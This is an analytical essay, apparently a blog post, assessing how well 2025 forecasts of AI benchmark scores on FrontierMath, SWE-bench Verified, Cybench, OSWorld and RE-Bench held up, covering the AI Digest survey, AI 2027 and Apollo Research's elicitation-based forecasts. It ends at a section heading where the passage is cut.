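In May 2026, Epoch AI added a warning to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, it released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed.

The survey's question covered FrontierMath's original three tiers of difficulty, before Epoch added a fourth in summer 2025. According to Our World in Data, those tiers had 300 problems before the correction. Epoch corrected 123 and dropped five, so about 57% of the original set had no known error. If models could score points only on those problems, a score of 40.7% would mean that the best model solved about 71% of them. That is an extreme assumption, because a model may sometimes get the expected answer to a badly written problem. But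 a Manifold trader quoted an Epoch finding that 57% of FrontierMath problems had been solved in at least one run by any model, which matches the share with no known error, though this may be a coincidence.

The errors may help explain why scores fell short of 75%, which puzzled Epoch's analyst when he reviewed the survey in January 2026. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so he thought a forecast of 75% for the end of 2025 would not have been unreasonable. He blamed himself for reading too much into the difficulty levels and o3's sudden jump, but faulty problems were probably part of the reason too. The corrected version raised scores across the board and left the models in broadly the same order, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

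The resolution of 40.7% is still correct, because AI Digest asked about the benchmark as it existed in 2025 and the respondents' baselines also came from uncorrected problems. But the score is a poor guide to how much mathematics the models could do by then.

### Why the SWE-bench forecast was too high

People who expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified gave Epoch AI three main reasons. They thought coding suited the new reasoning models. They knew that developers worked hard to raise their scores on this benchmark. They also expected the usual quick climb to a ceiling near 90%, since the record was apparently already at 72%. Epoch's analyst thought all three arguments were broadly right and was slightly puzzled that the result was only 80.9%. Lifland notes in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that his own scenario's forecast of 85% was also too high.

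A bad baseline could account for most of the error. A respondent who started from 71.7% and answered 88% expected the odds to rise 2.9-fold. From the acceptable baseline of 62%, the same rise gives about 82.5%, which is close to the result. But a respondent who started from 55% and answered 88% expected a sixfold rise. From 62%, that gives 91%, so a better baseline would have made this forecast worse. Both kinds of respondent contributed to the median, and we can't tell from it which kind was typical.

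Faults in the benchmark are another possible explanation. Epoch's analyst doubted this because earlier studies had put the error rate at 5% to 10% and models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. A month later, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported a higher error rate. OpenAI had audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct fixes. If no model could pass those tests, the maximum score would be about 84%, and 80.9% would be close to it.

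Later scores rule out a ceiling that low. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on 1 September 2026, so models can pass most of the faulty tests. Some of those passes may come from memorization. OpenAI also found signs that models had learned from solutions in their training data, and a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that wrongly rejects every other fix. The 97% is therefore only weak evidence that the 2025 forecast was too early rather than too high.

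Differences in how people ran the test were also large enough to matter. *AI in 2025*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 74% shortly after their release, seven points below the resolution. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved "significantly" when Epoch retested key models after upgrading its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026. AI Digest had asked for the best performance by any system, so it was fair to count a score from a developer's favourable setup. Anyone who forecast the score on a standard scaffold was predicting a different quantity.

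### Cybench and the score that AI Digest missed

Epoch AI draws two explanations for the low Cybench forecasts from the few dozen respondents who explained their answers. Some didn't extend the existing trend and said only that the tasks seemed hard. Others expected AI companies to keep high scores quiet, because a model that is good at hacking competitions would attract scrutiny. Those respondents were in effect forecasting what companies would publish, so their answers may have been well below what they thought models could do.

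Neither explanation mentions the baseline, which was too low. AI Digest told respondents that the record was 35%, held by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. In odds, the better baseline is 1.52 times the printed one. The respondents expected the odds to triple, which takes 45% to about 71%, compared with their median of 62% and the result of 82%. The total error splits like this:

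2.79 = 1.52 (baseline) × 1.84 (multiple)

About two-fifths of the error, on a logarithmic scale, therefore arose because AI Digest had overlooked a score. The share is approximate because the Institute may have run its test differently from whoever produced the 35%. It is also right only if respondents used the printed number, and those who judged the tasks by their apparent difficulty may have ignored it. Even with the better baseline, respondents expected too little progress.

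The question referred to Cybench's "original 40 tasks", but Anthropic had reimplemented only 39 of them. Its Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of those, or 82%. With the missing task included, the score would have been 80% or 82.5%, so the forecast was at least 18 points too low either way.

### OSWorld's revised test and revised result

Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast of 60% fairly close when the result was 66.3%. After Epoch published its analysis, the result rose to 72.6%, which doubled the gap from about six points to nearly 13. The best AI system had then matched the 72.4% that computer science students scored when the benchmark's creators tested them.

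Optimistic respondents saw OSWorld as a set of engineering problems that would be solved with time and effort. Pessimistic respondents thought its tasks depended on understanding images, which was difficult for language models. Epoch's analyst thinks the pessimists overestimated this obstacle, since an agent can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface.

The benchmark also changed while the question was open. A major update in July 2025 altered most of the tasks and produced OSWorld-Verified. The developers have since changed another 10% of the instructions, and about 10% of the tasks depend on live data from the web. In the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, Lifland said that the question should be settled on the original version "as best we can estimate". He planned to ask the benchmark's developers for a score and,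 failing that, to make his best guess or cancel the question. A trader later reread the criteria and comments and concluded that scores on the revised version did count.

If 72.6% is a score on the revised version, the equivalent score on the original can be estimated from two systems with scores on both, which another trader on Manifold had found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went up from 26–28% on the original to about 36% on the revision, but OpenAI's computer-using agent went down from 36% to about 31% when each had up to 100 steps. The revision raised the first system's odds of success by about half and cut the second's by about a fifth. Reversing those changes in odds for the 72.6% score gives 64% or 77% on the original. Two much weaker systems are limited evidence for converting a strong system's score, but the forecast of 60% is too low under both conversions.

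Traders also had to decide what counted as a single attempt. One trader judged that an agent that explored ten branches during a task complied with the rules, because it chose between the branches itself without seeing the grader's verdict. His reading seems reasonable, but the printed baseline of 24.5% came from a time when systems were much simpler and the best one combined GPT-4o with a scaffold called OSCAR. Part of the threefold rise since then is therefore due to better scaffolds, which the question allowed.

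### How RE-Bench scores work

Two of RE-Bench's seven problems are about making a program run faster, three are about reducing a model's prediction error, and two are about winning more often. To average these different measures, METR rescales each problem's score so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's strong reference solution gets 1. An agent that beats the reference solution scores above 1.

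A score can exceed 1, but only up to a limit. The survey's background notes estimated this limit for each problem: 1.36, 2.53, 1.25, 1.81, 2.51, 1.80 and 1.48. The average is 1.82, so with a baseline of 0.60, any expected multiple above about 3 gives a score that should be out of reach. Some respondents still forecast more than 1.82, and Epoch AI suspects that they hadn't considered the limit.

Epoch describes 1.82 as the theoretical maximum, which is a little too strict. AI Digest presented the ceilings in its notes as estimates of what a person could achieve in a week, and put the maximum at around 2.0 with no time limit. A forecast of 1.9 was therefore very unlikely to come true, but not impossible.

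The median forecast of 1.1 was far below either limit. With eight hours for each problem, METR's median human expert scored 0.66 and one at the 90th percentile scored 1.22. The respondents expected AI systems to go from slightly below the median expert to slightly below the 90th percentile in a year, and the result, 1.13, was close to their forecast. The o3 announcement only moved the baseline from 0.60 to 0.61. Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project did worse relative to the other respondents on this question than on any other, because they had expected faster progress.

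The RE-Bench forecast may be the most successful of the five, but the test was incomplete. The question was about the score on the "original 7" problems, and the 1.13 is the average for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of them. Depending on which two are missing, the average ceiling for the other five could range from 1.54 to 2.03. Gemini's overall score would have been 0.98 if it had averaged 0.6 on the missing problems, and 1.24 if it had averaged 1.5. To match the forecast of 1.1, it would have needed to average about 1.03 on them.

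Another problem is that the question was about the best AI system, and Epoch thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini if someone had tested them. The time allowed for each problem may also have differed. The 0.61 baseline was the best of 128 half-hour attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on each problem, a total of 64 hours, whereas METR gave OpenAI's o4-mini a total of 32 hours when it tested that model on five of the problems in 2025.

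## AI 2027's forecasts of coding and computer-use scores

AI Digest at least printed a baseline beside each question in its survey. A widely read scenario from the following spring made mid-2025 forecasts for two of the same benchmarks and gave a baseline for only one. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tell the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI develops from clumsy agents in 2025 to systems that outperform people at every task by the end of 2027. They published it on 3 April 2025. In the footnotes, they forecast two scores for "mid-2025":

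- 85% on SWE-bench Verified. The footnote has a link to the public leaderboard but no starting score.
- 65% on OSWorld, compared with 38% for OpenAI's Operator agent and 70% for a typical skilled person who isn't an expert.

For 2025 and 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues relied heavily on extending straight lines, including lines through benchmark scores. They don't show the line behind the 85%, but one that fits is easy to find. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models scored 33.4% on SWE-bench Verified in June 2024 and 62.3% in February 2025, a gain of 3.6 points a month. Six more months at that rate gives 84%. Multiplying the odds by a constant factor each month instead gives 80%, because this method accounts for the ceiling at 100%. Drawing the line on the wrong scale could therefore have made a forecast four points too high.

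It is also unclear whether the authors expected these scores. 2027 was their single most likely year for the events in the story, but their median dates were later. One of them, Scott Alexander, suggested treating the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" case in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. A scenario built from the most likely next steps also tends to run fast, because a step that should take two months can finish a year late but at most two months early. The authors should therefore have expected results to fall somewhat short of the scenario.

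### One attempt or several

Anyone checking the 85% forecast has to choose a starting score, and the possible scores in April 2025 ranged from 62% to 72%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how many attempts testers allowed.

In one attempt that Anthropic describes, the agent took 12 steps to reproduce a fault, edit the code and check the repair. Some other attempts took more than 100 turns. The agent can run its own checks but can't see the tests used to score it. It submits one fix, which passes or fails.

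With parallel attempts, the tester runs the agent several times on the same problem, and a selector picks one of the fixes to submit. The selector may be a vote or a second model trained to rank fixes. For a "pass@k" score, by contrast, the tester counts a problem as solved if any of k fixes passes the hidden tests, which in effect assumes a perfect selector.

Suppose an agent faces 100 problems. It always solves 50 of them, solves another 25 half the time, and never solves the rest. One attempt at each problem gives an average score of 62.5%. With four attempts, the chance of at least one correct fix on a problem in the middle group is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or 15/16, so the pass@4 score is 50 + 25 × 15/16 = 73.4%. A selector that picks one of the four attempts at random leaves the average score at 62.5%. One that always recognises a correct fix raises it to 73.4%, and the whole gain comes from the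 25 problems that the agent sometimes solves. A real selector usually scores somewhere between the two.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading coding model when the scenario came out, scored about 62% with one attempt. Anthropic's *The best AI for developers* advertised 70.3%, the score when a scoring model chose among parallel attempts. The gap was smaller for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5. Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that Verdent's coding agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 76.1% with one attempt and 81.2% when any of three attempts could count.

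The highest score on the public leaderboard, about 65%, also came from more than a plain single attempt. Augment Code, the company behind it, explains in *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* that Claude wrote the code and OpenAI's o1 served as an "ensembler", which combines or chooses between candidate answers. Augment decided against using this technique more heavily because it would cost too much in real work.

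### How much of the predicted gain arrived

When Lifland graded the scenario in early 2026, he used a baseline of 72% and a best actual score of 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. The table compares his baseline with three others. The last row uses scores from parallel attempts for both the baseline and the result, which is Claude Sonnet 4's 80.2%.

| Baseline | Result by end of August 2025 | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Share achieved |
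|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% (authors' grading) | 74.5% | 13 points | 2.5 points | 19% |
| 65% (public leaderboard) | 74.5% | 20 points | 9.5 points | 48% |
| 62.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one attempt) | 74.5% | 22.7 points | 12.2 points | 54% |
| 70.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, parallel) | 80.2% | 14.7 points | 9.9 points | 67% |

AI 2027's own baseline of 72% gives by far the worst result. It is probably the 71.7% that OpenAI claimed for o3 in December 2024. If so, the choice is odd, because Lifland had helped run the AI Digest survey, which rejected that score because it was the best of five attempts. The 19% would then come from comparing a starting score based on five attempts with a final score based on one.

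Only the last two rows compare starting and final scores measured under roughly the same conditions. In those rows, progress was 54% and 67% of what the scenario predicted, or 46% and 62% when measured in log-odds. Actual progress was therefore probably between half and two-thirds of the prediction. The forecast of 85% was too high in every row, but a reader who saw only the 19% figure would think coding agents had almost stopped improving.

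### Whether parallel attempts should count

The blog post *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) rated the scenario much more favorably. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 82% with parallel attempts, which Anthropic announced on 29 September 2025, and concluded that the forecast was three points too high and a month early. It argued that benchmarks measure what AI can do rather than what it costs, and that nobody could have bought such a score at any price before 2025.

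Aaron Staley objected in the comments that an AI system shouldn't be allowed to spend more on a problem than a person would cost, and nobody outside Anthropic knew how many attempts it had used. On a different benchmark, it had used up to 256. He also suspected that the scoring model might not work on software outside the benchmark. He noted that the top score on the public leaderboard had been 65.4% when AI 2027 came out, so its forecast probably hadn't started from 70.3%.

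*AI 2027* sets no limit on cost or attempts, so the cost objection doesn't apply, though it would be decisive under AI Digest's rules. Staley's doubt about the scoring model matters more for how useful the agents are than for a forecast of their score. His argument from the leaderboard is the strongest, because the footnote links to the leaderboard. Lifland's later grading also supports him, because it uses 74.5% as the best score even though a score of 80.2% from parallel attempts was available. But if parallel attempts are excluded from the result, they should be excluded from the baseline too. That would rule out a baseline of 70.3%, and also one of 72% if that score came from o3.

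Even with parallel attempts counted, scores rose a third more slowly than the scenario predicted. Staley calculated that the forecast required a gain of about 15 points in five months from 70.3%, and that the gain with Sonnet 4.5 was 12 points in six months.

Scores passed 85% the following spring. There's An AI For That, a website that collects developers' own figures, lists 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. The scenario predicted 85% by the end of August, which allowed 150 days. By this list it took at most 378 days, so progress ran at 40% of the predicted speed or slightly faster.

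### What the SWE-bench tests miss

The hidden tests can reject correct fixes and accept wrong ones. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark after its audit, which implied that about 16% of the problems had tests that rejected correct fixes. These faults matter little at a score of 62%, when a model still has many sound problems left to solve. They matter much more near 85%, where nearly all the remaining problems may be faulty. *AI 2027* in effect predicted that agents would solve almost every problem that could be solved fairly.

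OpenAI also found signs that models had memorized solutions. A reader had raised this problem in the summer of 2025, in the comments on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025). The benchmark's problems had been public since 2023, before most leading models finished training. The reader suggested using SWE-bench-Live, which has newer problems and on which the top score was about 19%. Those problems may also have been harder, so the lower score doesn't show how much memorization raised scores on the older benchmark.

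In March 2026, METR reported the opposite fault, that the tests accept many fixes that a software project would reject. It asked four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 fixes written by AI and 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human fixes, which shows how strict and variable such reviews are. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score.

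Even after that adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the automatic score across five models. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some were just untidy, but some broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the problem. Subtracting the average gap from Opus 4.1's 74.5% leaves about 50%, though METR didn't test that model.

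METR cautions that the agents, unlike human programmers, could not respond to the reviewers, and that better prompting might fix many of the faults. It found only weak evidence that approval rates were rising more slowly than test scores. The estimated difference was 9.6 points a year, but it shrank and lost statistical significance when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

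METR also had the maintainers review some fixes that failed the automatic tests. These covered 27 problems, and the tests had wrongly rejected a good fix in only one. This can be consistent with OpenAI's audit, because a test that could reject a correct fix can also reject a bad one. OpenAI looked at problems that models often failed and asked whether a correct fix could fail the tests, while METR asked whether the particular fixes that failed were good enough to accept.

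METR's finding matters less to the forecast than OpenAI's, because lenient tests raised both the baseline and the result. It matters more to the scenario's story, in which the 85% score represents agents that make substantial changes to code on their own.

### What "mid-2025" meant

*Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* checked both mid-2025 forecasts in mid-July of that year. The best leaderboard score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from about 65% to 75%, half of the predicted gain. The best OSWorld score had risen from 38.1% to 45.2%. The author suggested that progress might be half as fast as forecast, which would delay the scenario's self-improving AI from 2027 to 2029.

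An *AI 2027* co-author replied that the numbers were for the end of each period, so "mid-2025" meant the end of August. He admitted that the team had never made this clear and that the middle of the period was also a natural reading.

The difference is large for such a short forecast. Mid-July was 103 days after publication, and the end of August was 150. A straight line from 65% to the scenario's 85% gives a score of about 79% by mid-July. The actual gain of 10 points was 73% of the gain expected by then, but 50% of the full gain to 85%. Neither percentage is precise, because scores jump when companies release new models, and a launch delayed by a few weeks can change the result.

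The later deadline made the scenario look better in July, but it didn't help much because SWE-bench scores hardly moved over the summer. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August, scored 74.9%, about the same as the leaderboard's 75% in July.

*Checking in on AI-2027* also used August as the deadline but accepted scores from the end of September as nearly good enough. It calculated that events were taking five months instead of four, and that the scenario's developments for January 2027 would slip to about June. This calculation treats 82% as if it were 85% and counts from late April. A delay can be measured only once the target has been reached, which didn't happen on SWE-bench until the following spring.

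### OSWorld and OSWorld-Verified

The OSWorld forecast had a clear baseline, but OSWorld's makers changed the test before the forecast's deadline. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (28 July 2025) reports that about ten people spent two months dealing with some 300 reported faults.

Many of the faults came from the live web. Shopping sites had started blocking automated visitors, and a site for testing internet speed had removed the export feature that one task required. Other tasks had graders that were too narrow. One task asked the agent to double-space two paragraphs, and the grader should have accepted either way of treating the blank line between them. The makers had marked another task, changing the background of a code editor, as impossible, but agents did it with an extension.

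XLANG Lab says it mostly changed the graders and rewrote instructions only when necessary, to keep scores continuous. But Epoch AI says the update changed most of the instructions as well as the graders, which it describes as highly unusual for a benchmark of this kind. XLANG Lab calls the new version an "in-place upgrade" and left it at the same web address. Anyone who downloaded OSWorld in August 2025 got a different test from the one in the forecast. XLANG Lab advises comparing new results only with other new results.

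The revision raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 28% to 35.8% but lowered the score of Operator, the forecast's baseline, from 38% to 31%. Operator had up to 200 steps per task on the old test and 100 on the new one. The lower limit probably doesn't explain the fall, because doubling the limit from 50 steps to 100 on the new test added only 0.1 points.

With scores moving in both directions, there is no obvious way to restate the 65% target. A forecaster could keep Operator as the baseline, because the footnote names it. Or she could switch to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the higher score of the two on the new test, since the forecast was about the best agents. She must also decide what the original forecast predicted: a score 1.71 times as high, a gain of 27 points, or odds 3.03 times as high. Each combination gives a target on OSWorld-Verified:

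| What stays the same | From Operator's 31% | From Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 35.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of scores (1.71) | 53.0% | 61.2% |
| Gain in points (27) | 58.0% | 62.8% |
| Ratio of odds (3.03) | 57.7% | 62.8% |

Judging by two results, the forecast was about right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4%, which beats four of these six targets and is 1.4 points below the other two. That score came a month after the deadline, but an agent called CoACT-1 had already reached 60.76% by 28 July. CoACT-1's score beats all three targets in the Operator column and is slightly below all three in the Claude column.

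The Claude scores also allow a harsher assessment of the forecast. The revision raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's odds of success by a factor of 1.43. If it had raised every agent's odds by the same factor, a score of 65% on the old test would correspond to about 73% on the new one, and Sonnet 4.5 would fall well short of that. Staley made a similar conversion from the new test to the old one and called the OSWorld forecast "a huge miss". After learning that Operator's score had fallen, he withdrew the claim that progress was obviously slower.

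*Checking in on AI-2027* treats the two versions as interchangeable, partly because skilled people score about 70% on both. That argument is weak because XLANG Lab announced the new version using the human score of about 72% from its original study, which doesn't show how people would do on the revised tasks.

Other test conditions could easily change a score by more than the 1.4-point gap. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* lists Sonnet 4.5 at only 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps per task. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* says that eight tasks involving Google Drive, worth about 2.2 points in total, may fail to start properly. The dispute over parallel attempts also applies here. On 3 October, an agent framework called Agent S3 reached about 70% by running GPT-5 ten times on each task and choosing the best run. If that counts, agents passed 65% on the new test about a month late.

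### The pace of progress across the whole scenario

Lifland and his colleagues wanted one number for how fast reality was moving compared with their story. They call it the pace of progress. A value of 1 means exactly on schedule, 2 means twice as fast, and 0.5 means half as fast. For a benchmark score, the simplest formula that fits this definition is

pace = (actual score − starting score) / (predicted score − starting score)

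With Lifland's numbers for SWE-bench Verified, the formula gives (74.5 − 72)/(85 − 72), or 0.19. For a quantity that grows by doubling, such as revenue, the formula should use logarithms.

Another way to measure pace is to divide the time the scenario allowed by the time events took. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario has a company reaching $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, so a step that should have taken two or three months took about six, a pace of between a third and a half. The two methods agree if progress follows the expected curve at a constant fraction of its speed, but on SWE-bench they clearly don't. The score had covered 19% of the distance to the forecast by August 2025, or 54% with a single-attempt baseline, but the arrival time gives a pace of at least 0.4.

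Lifland's overall result was about 65%, from a range of 58% to 66%. These figures come from grouping the predictions into categories and taking the mean or median of the categories. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The gap exists because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. If those seven had an average pace of exactly 1, the other eight would have to average about 0.53 for all 15 to average 0.75. Counting each prediction separately gives computing power 47% of the weight. If it were one of five equally weighted categories, and the rest still averaged 0.53, the overall pace would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.62, close to Lifland's figure.

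Lifland prefers categories because the team is more uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power than about how much computing power there will be. This reason is sensible, but it means the 65% depends partly on a judgement about which predictions matter. Problems with the baselines also affect the categories. The pace for coding time horizons was 0.66 or 1.04 depending on which of two published curves Lifland used, and AI's effect on research speed scored badly mainly because the team had since lowered its estimate of the starting value.

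The dates depend heavily on which average is used. The scenario's rapid takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, spans 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or Lifland's range of late 2027 to mid-2029. Superintelligence would arrive around July 2028 using the median of individual predictions, 0.84, and around January 2030 using the lowest category figure, 0.58. Lifland then moved his range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because he expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

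An August 2026 update to AI 2027 raised the estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may reflect faster progress, but the update also changed the list of predictions. It dropped the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025 and the computing forecasts for late 2025, and split one estimate of AI's effect on research into two, for public and internal systems.

Dropping one low score can raise an average of so few predictions by several percentage points. If SWE-bench Verified had a pace of 0.19 in the first grading, removing it would lift the mean of the individual predictions from 75% to 79%, even if actual progress had not changed. Finding out whether progress had sped up would require grading the same list of predictions against both sets of data, with the same weights.

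## A statistical forecast for ordinary and for best-performing agents

*AI 2027* did not state how hard testers could push a model to raise its score, so nobody could settle the argument over its coding forecast. A few weeks before the scenario came out, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, had accounted for that effort, called elicitation, in its own forecast. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicts a best SWE-bench Verified score for January 2026 of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation.

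Elicitation is the effort that testers put into prompts, tools and computing budget to get a model's best performance. For the low-elicitation forecast, Apollo ran models in its own simple scaffold, without optimising it for the test or giving the agent extra computing power at test time. For the high-elicitation forecast, it used the best published scores. The low forecast is therefore for a setup that someone could repeat with later models, whereas the high forecast is for a record score, which can rise because people build better scaffolds, even if the models stay the same.

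### From a release date to a score

Apollo first predicted a general measure of ability from a model's release date, using a straight line. It then converted that measure into a benchmark score, using an S-shaped curve. In symbols:

Elo = a + b × release date

score = L × σ(k × (Elo − m))

The Elo rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. As in chess, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. In the second equation, σ is the same logistic function that Ho and colleagues used, and L is the highest possible score. An agent with a rating of m scores half of L, and k sets how steeply scores rise around that point. To forecast January 2026, Apollo took the expected top rating for that date from the line and put it into the curve.

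Using Elo as an intermediate step makes up for a shortage of data. Apollo had SWE-bench scores for only 17 models in its simple scaffold. Many more models have Elo ratings, which help to fit the line even if nobody has run those models as agents.

Apollo compared six methods. Two predict the score directly from either the release date or the computing power used in pre-training. The other four use one of those inputs to predict either Elo or PC-1, and then use that result to predict the score. PC-1, the first principal component, is the weighted combination of a model's benchmark scores that best captures how models differ. Earlier research had found that it explains around 80% of the variation.

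Apollo compared the methods with a backtest, fitting each one to older data and checking its predictions against known results. The test used 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard for language models. Apollo described the route from date to Elo to score as "competitive", not as the clear winner, and said that the availability of data had also influenced its choice. Release dates and Elo ratings are public, but companies often keep their training compute secret. The backtest supports the forecasts only indirectly, because the leaderboard's benchmarks consist of questions and short instructions, not long tasks for agents.

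Later work gives some idea of how accurate the second step can be by itself. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, using five known scores for each model and data from before its release, with a median error of 4.83 points. Apollo also had to predict the ability of models that didn't exist yet, so its errors should be larger.

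### Where the curve and a plain multiple part

If the ceiling L is 100%, using a straight line as the input to the S-curve makes the odds grow by the same factor every year. Apollo's method then uses a baseline and an expected multiple, but applies them to the odds instead of the score.

With low elicitation, the forecast rises from 54% in January 2026 to 90% in January 2028. The odds therefore rise from 1.17 to 9, which is 7.7-fold in two years, or about 2.8-fold a year. This implied multiple is approximate because Apollo estimated the date for 90% in a separate simulation, whose median may not match the main forecast.

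Now take an invented agent that starts at 5%. If its odds grow 2.8-fold in the first year, its score rises to about 13%, roughly 2.5 times the starting score. A forecaster who saw only that first year might keep multiplying the score by 2.5:

| Years of growth | Multiplying the score | Following the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 13% | 13% |
| 2 | 32% | 29% |
| 3 | 82% | 53% |
| 4 | 209% (impossible) | 76% |

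After two years, the methods differ by only about four points, less than the effect of many scaffold changes. A year later, they differ by almost 30 points. The early factor works for an agent at 13% but would give an impossible score of 134% for an agent at 53%. A forecaster with data from only the first two years would struggle to tell which method was right, though by then the choice would matter a great deal.

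### SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026

The high forecast of 87% was about six points too high. The best published score with one attempt was 80.9%, for Claude Opus 4.5, and counting parallel attempts raises the record only to about 82%. The best acceptable score a year earlier had been 62%, so the odds would have had to grow about 4.1-fold to reach the forecast, but they grew 2.6-fold. Respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated by a similar amount, with a median forecast of 88%.

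The results most comparable to the low forecast come from runs by the benchmark's developers, who gave every model the same minimal agent, mini-SWE-agent, with a command line as its only tool. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, lists Opus 4.5 first at 76.8%, almost 23 points above the forecast of 54%. The tenth model on the list, the small Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 70.0%, so the forecast would have been far too low even without the leading models.

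The match is imperfect. Willison's list labels nearly all the top models "high reasoning", meaning they thought at length before acting, but Apollo's low level excluded this extra computing power. "Simple scaffold" is also a loose description. Epoch AI calls its own scaffold a simple loop, but it gives models two editing tools as well as a command line. The SWE-bench developers warn that scores from versions 1 and 2 of their minimal agent may not be comparable, because they take instructions from the model differently.

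Apollo expected elicitation to make a difference of 33 points. Scores for the same model in a minimal agent and in its developer's own setup suggest a much smaller effect. The scores in the table come from *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent software, except for the 87.6% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.7.

| Model | Minimal agent | Developer's setup | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
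|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0% | 87.6% | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| Apollo's forecasts | 54% | 87% | 33 | 5.7 |

(The 63.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet covers only 489 of the 500 problems. Counting the other 11 as failures gives the 62.3% used earlier for the same model.)

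The odds ratio stays between 1.1 and 1.6 with no clear trend, so the smaller gap in points for newer models doesn't show that scaffolds have stopped mattering. Much of the narrowing comes from scores approaching 100%.

A newer coding benchmark shows the same effect. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports scores for three models, each under three scaffolds. The best and worst scaffolds differ by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, which both score above 95%, but by 7.5 for the weaker Inkling. The corresponding odds ratios are 1.3, 1.8 and 2.1. The first two could be partly due to chance, since one point is only about six of the 642 tasks.

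Better software need not cost much more to run. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) presents an agent, built on mini-SWE-agent, that can extend itself while it works. With Gemini 3 Pro, it scored 77.4%, compared with 74.2% for mini-SWE-agent, and the cost rose only from $0.46 to $0.48 a problem.

### Why the low forecast missed

Apollo's forecast was 23 points too low, but most of that gap already existed when Apollo published, so faster progress than expected after that can explain only the rest. Extrapolating its low forecast backwards at 2.8-fold a year gives a score of about 32% for February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out that month and scores 52.8% in the minimal agent, almost the level that Apollo expected 11 months later.

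From there, the odds grew 2.96-fold to reach Opus 4.5's 76.8%, while Apollo's curve implies growth of 2.54-fold over the same 11 months. The total shortfall in odds therefore splits like this:

2.82 = 2.42 (starting level) × 1.16 (growth)

On a logarithmic scale, about 85% of the error comes from the starting level. That part of the error could arise because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better than the trend predicted, because the minimal agent elicits better performance from a model than Apollo's scaffold did, or both. The scores can't separate these two effects, but running Apollo's scaffold with Claude 3.7 Sonnet would. The second effect is plausible, since Apollo acknowledged that it hadn't put much effort into elicitation.

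The forecast growth rate looks much less accurate in the months that followed. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI had measured 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 in the same minimal agent, 16 months before Apollo expected low-elicitation agents to reach 90%. The odds of success had risen almost tenfold since Opus 4.5, though some of that rise may come from memorized solutions, and different testers ran the two models. Apollo's forecast for high-elicitation agents was more accurate. It expected them to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, and they passed that score within the interval.

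### Cybench and RE-Bench

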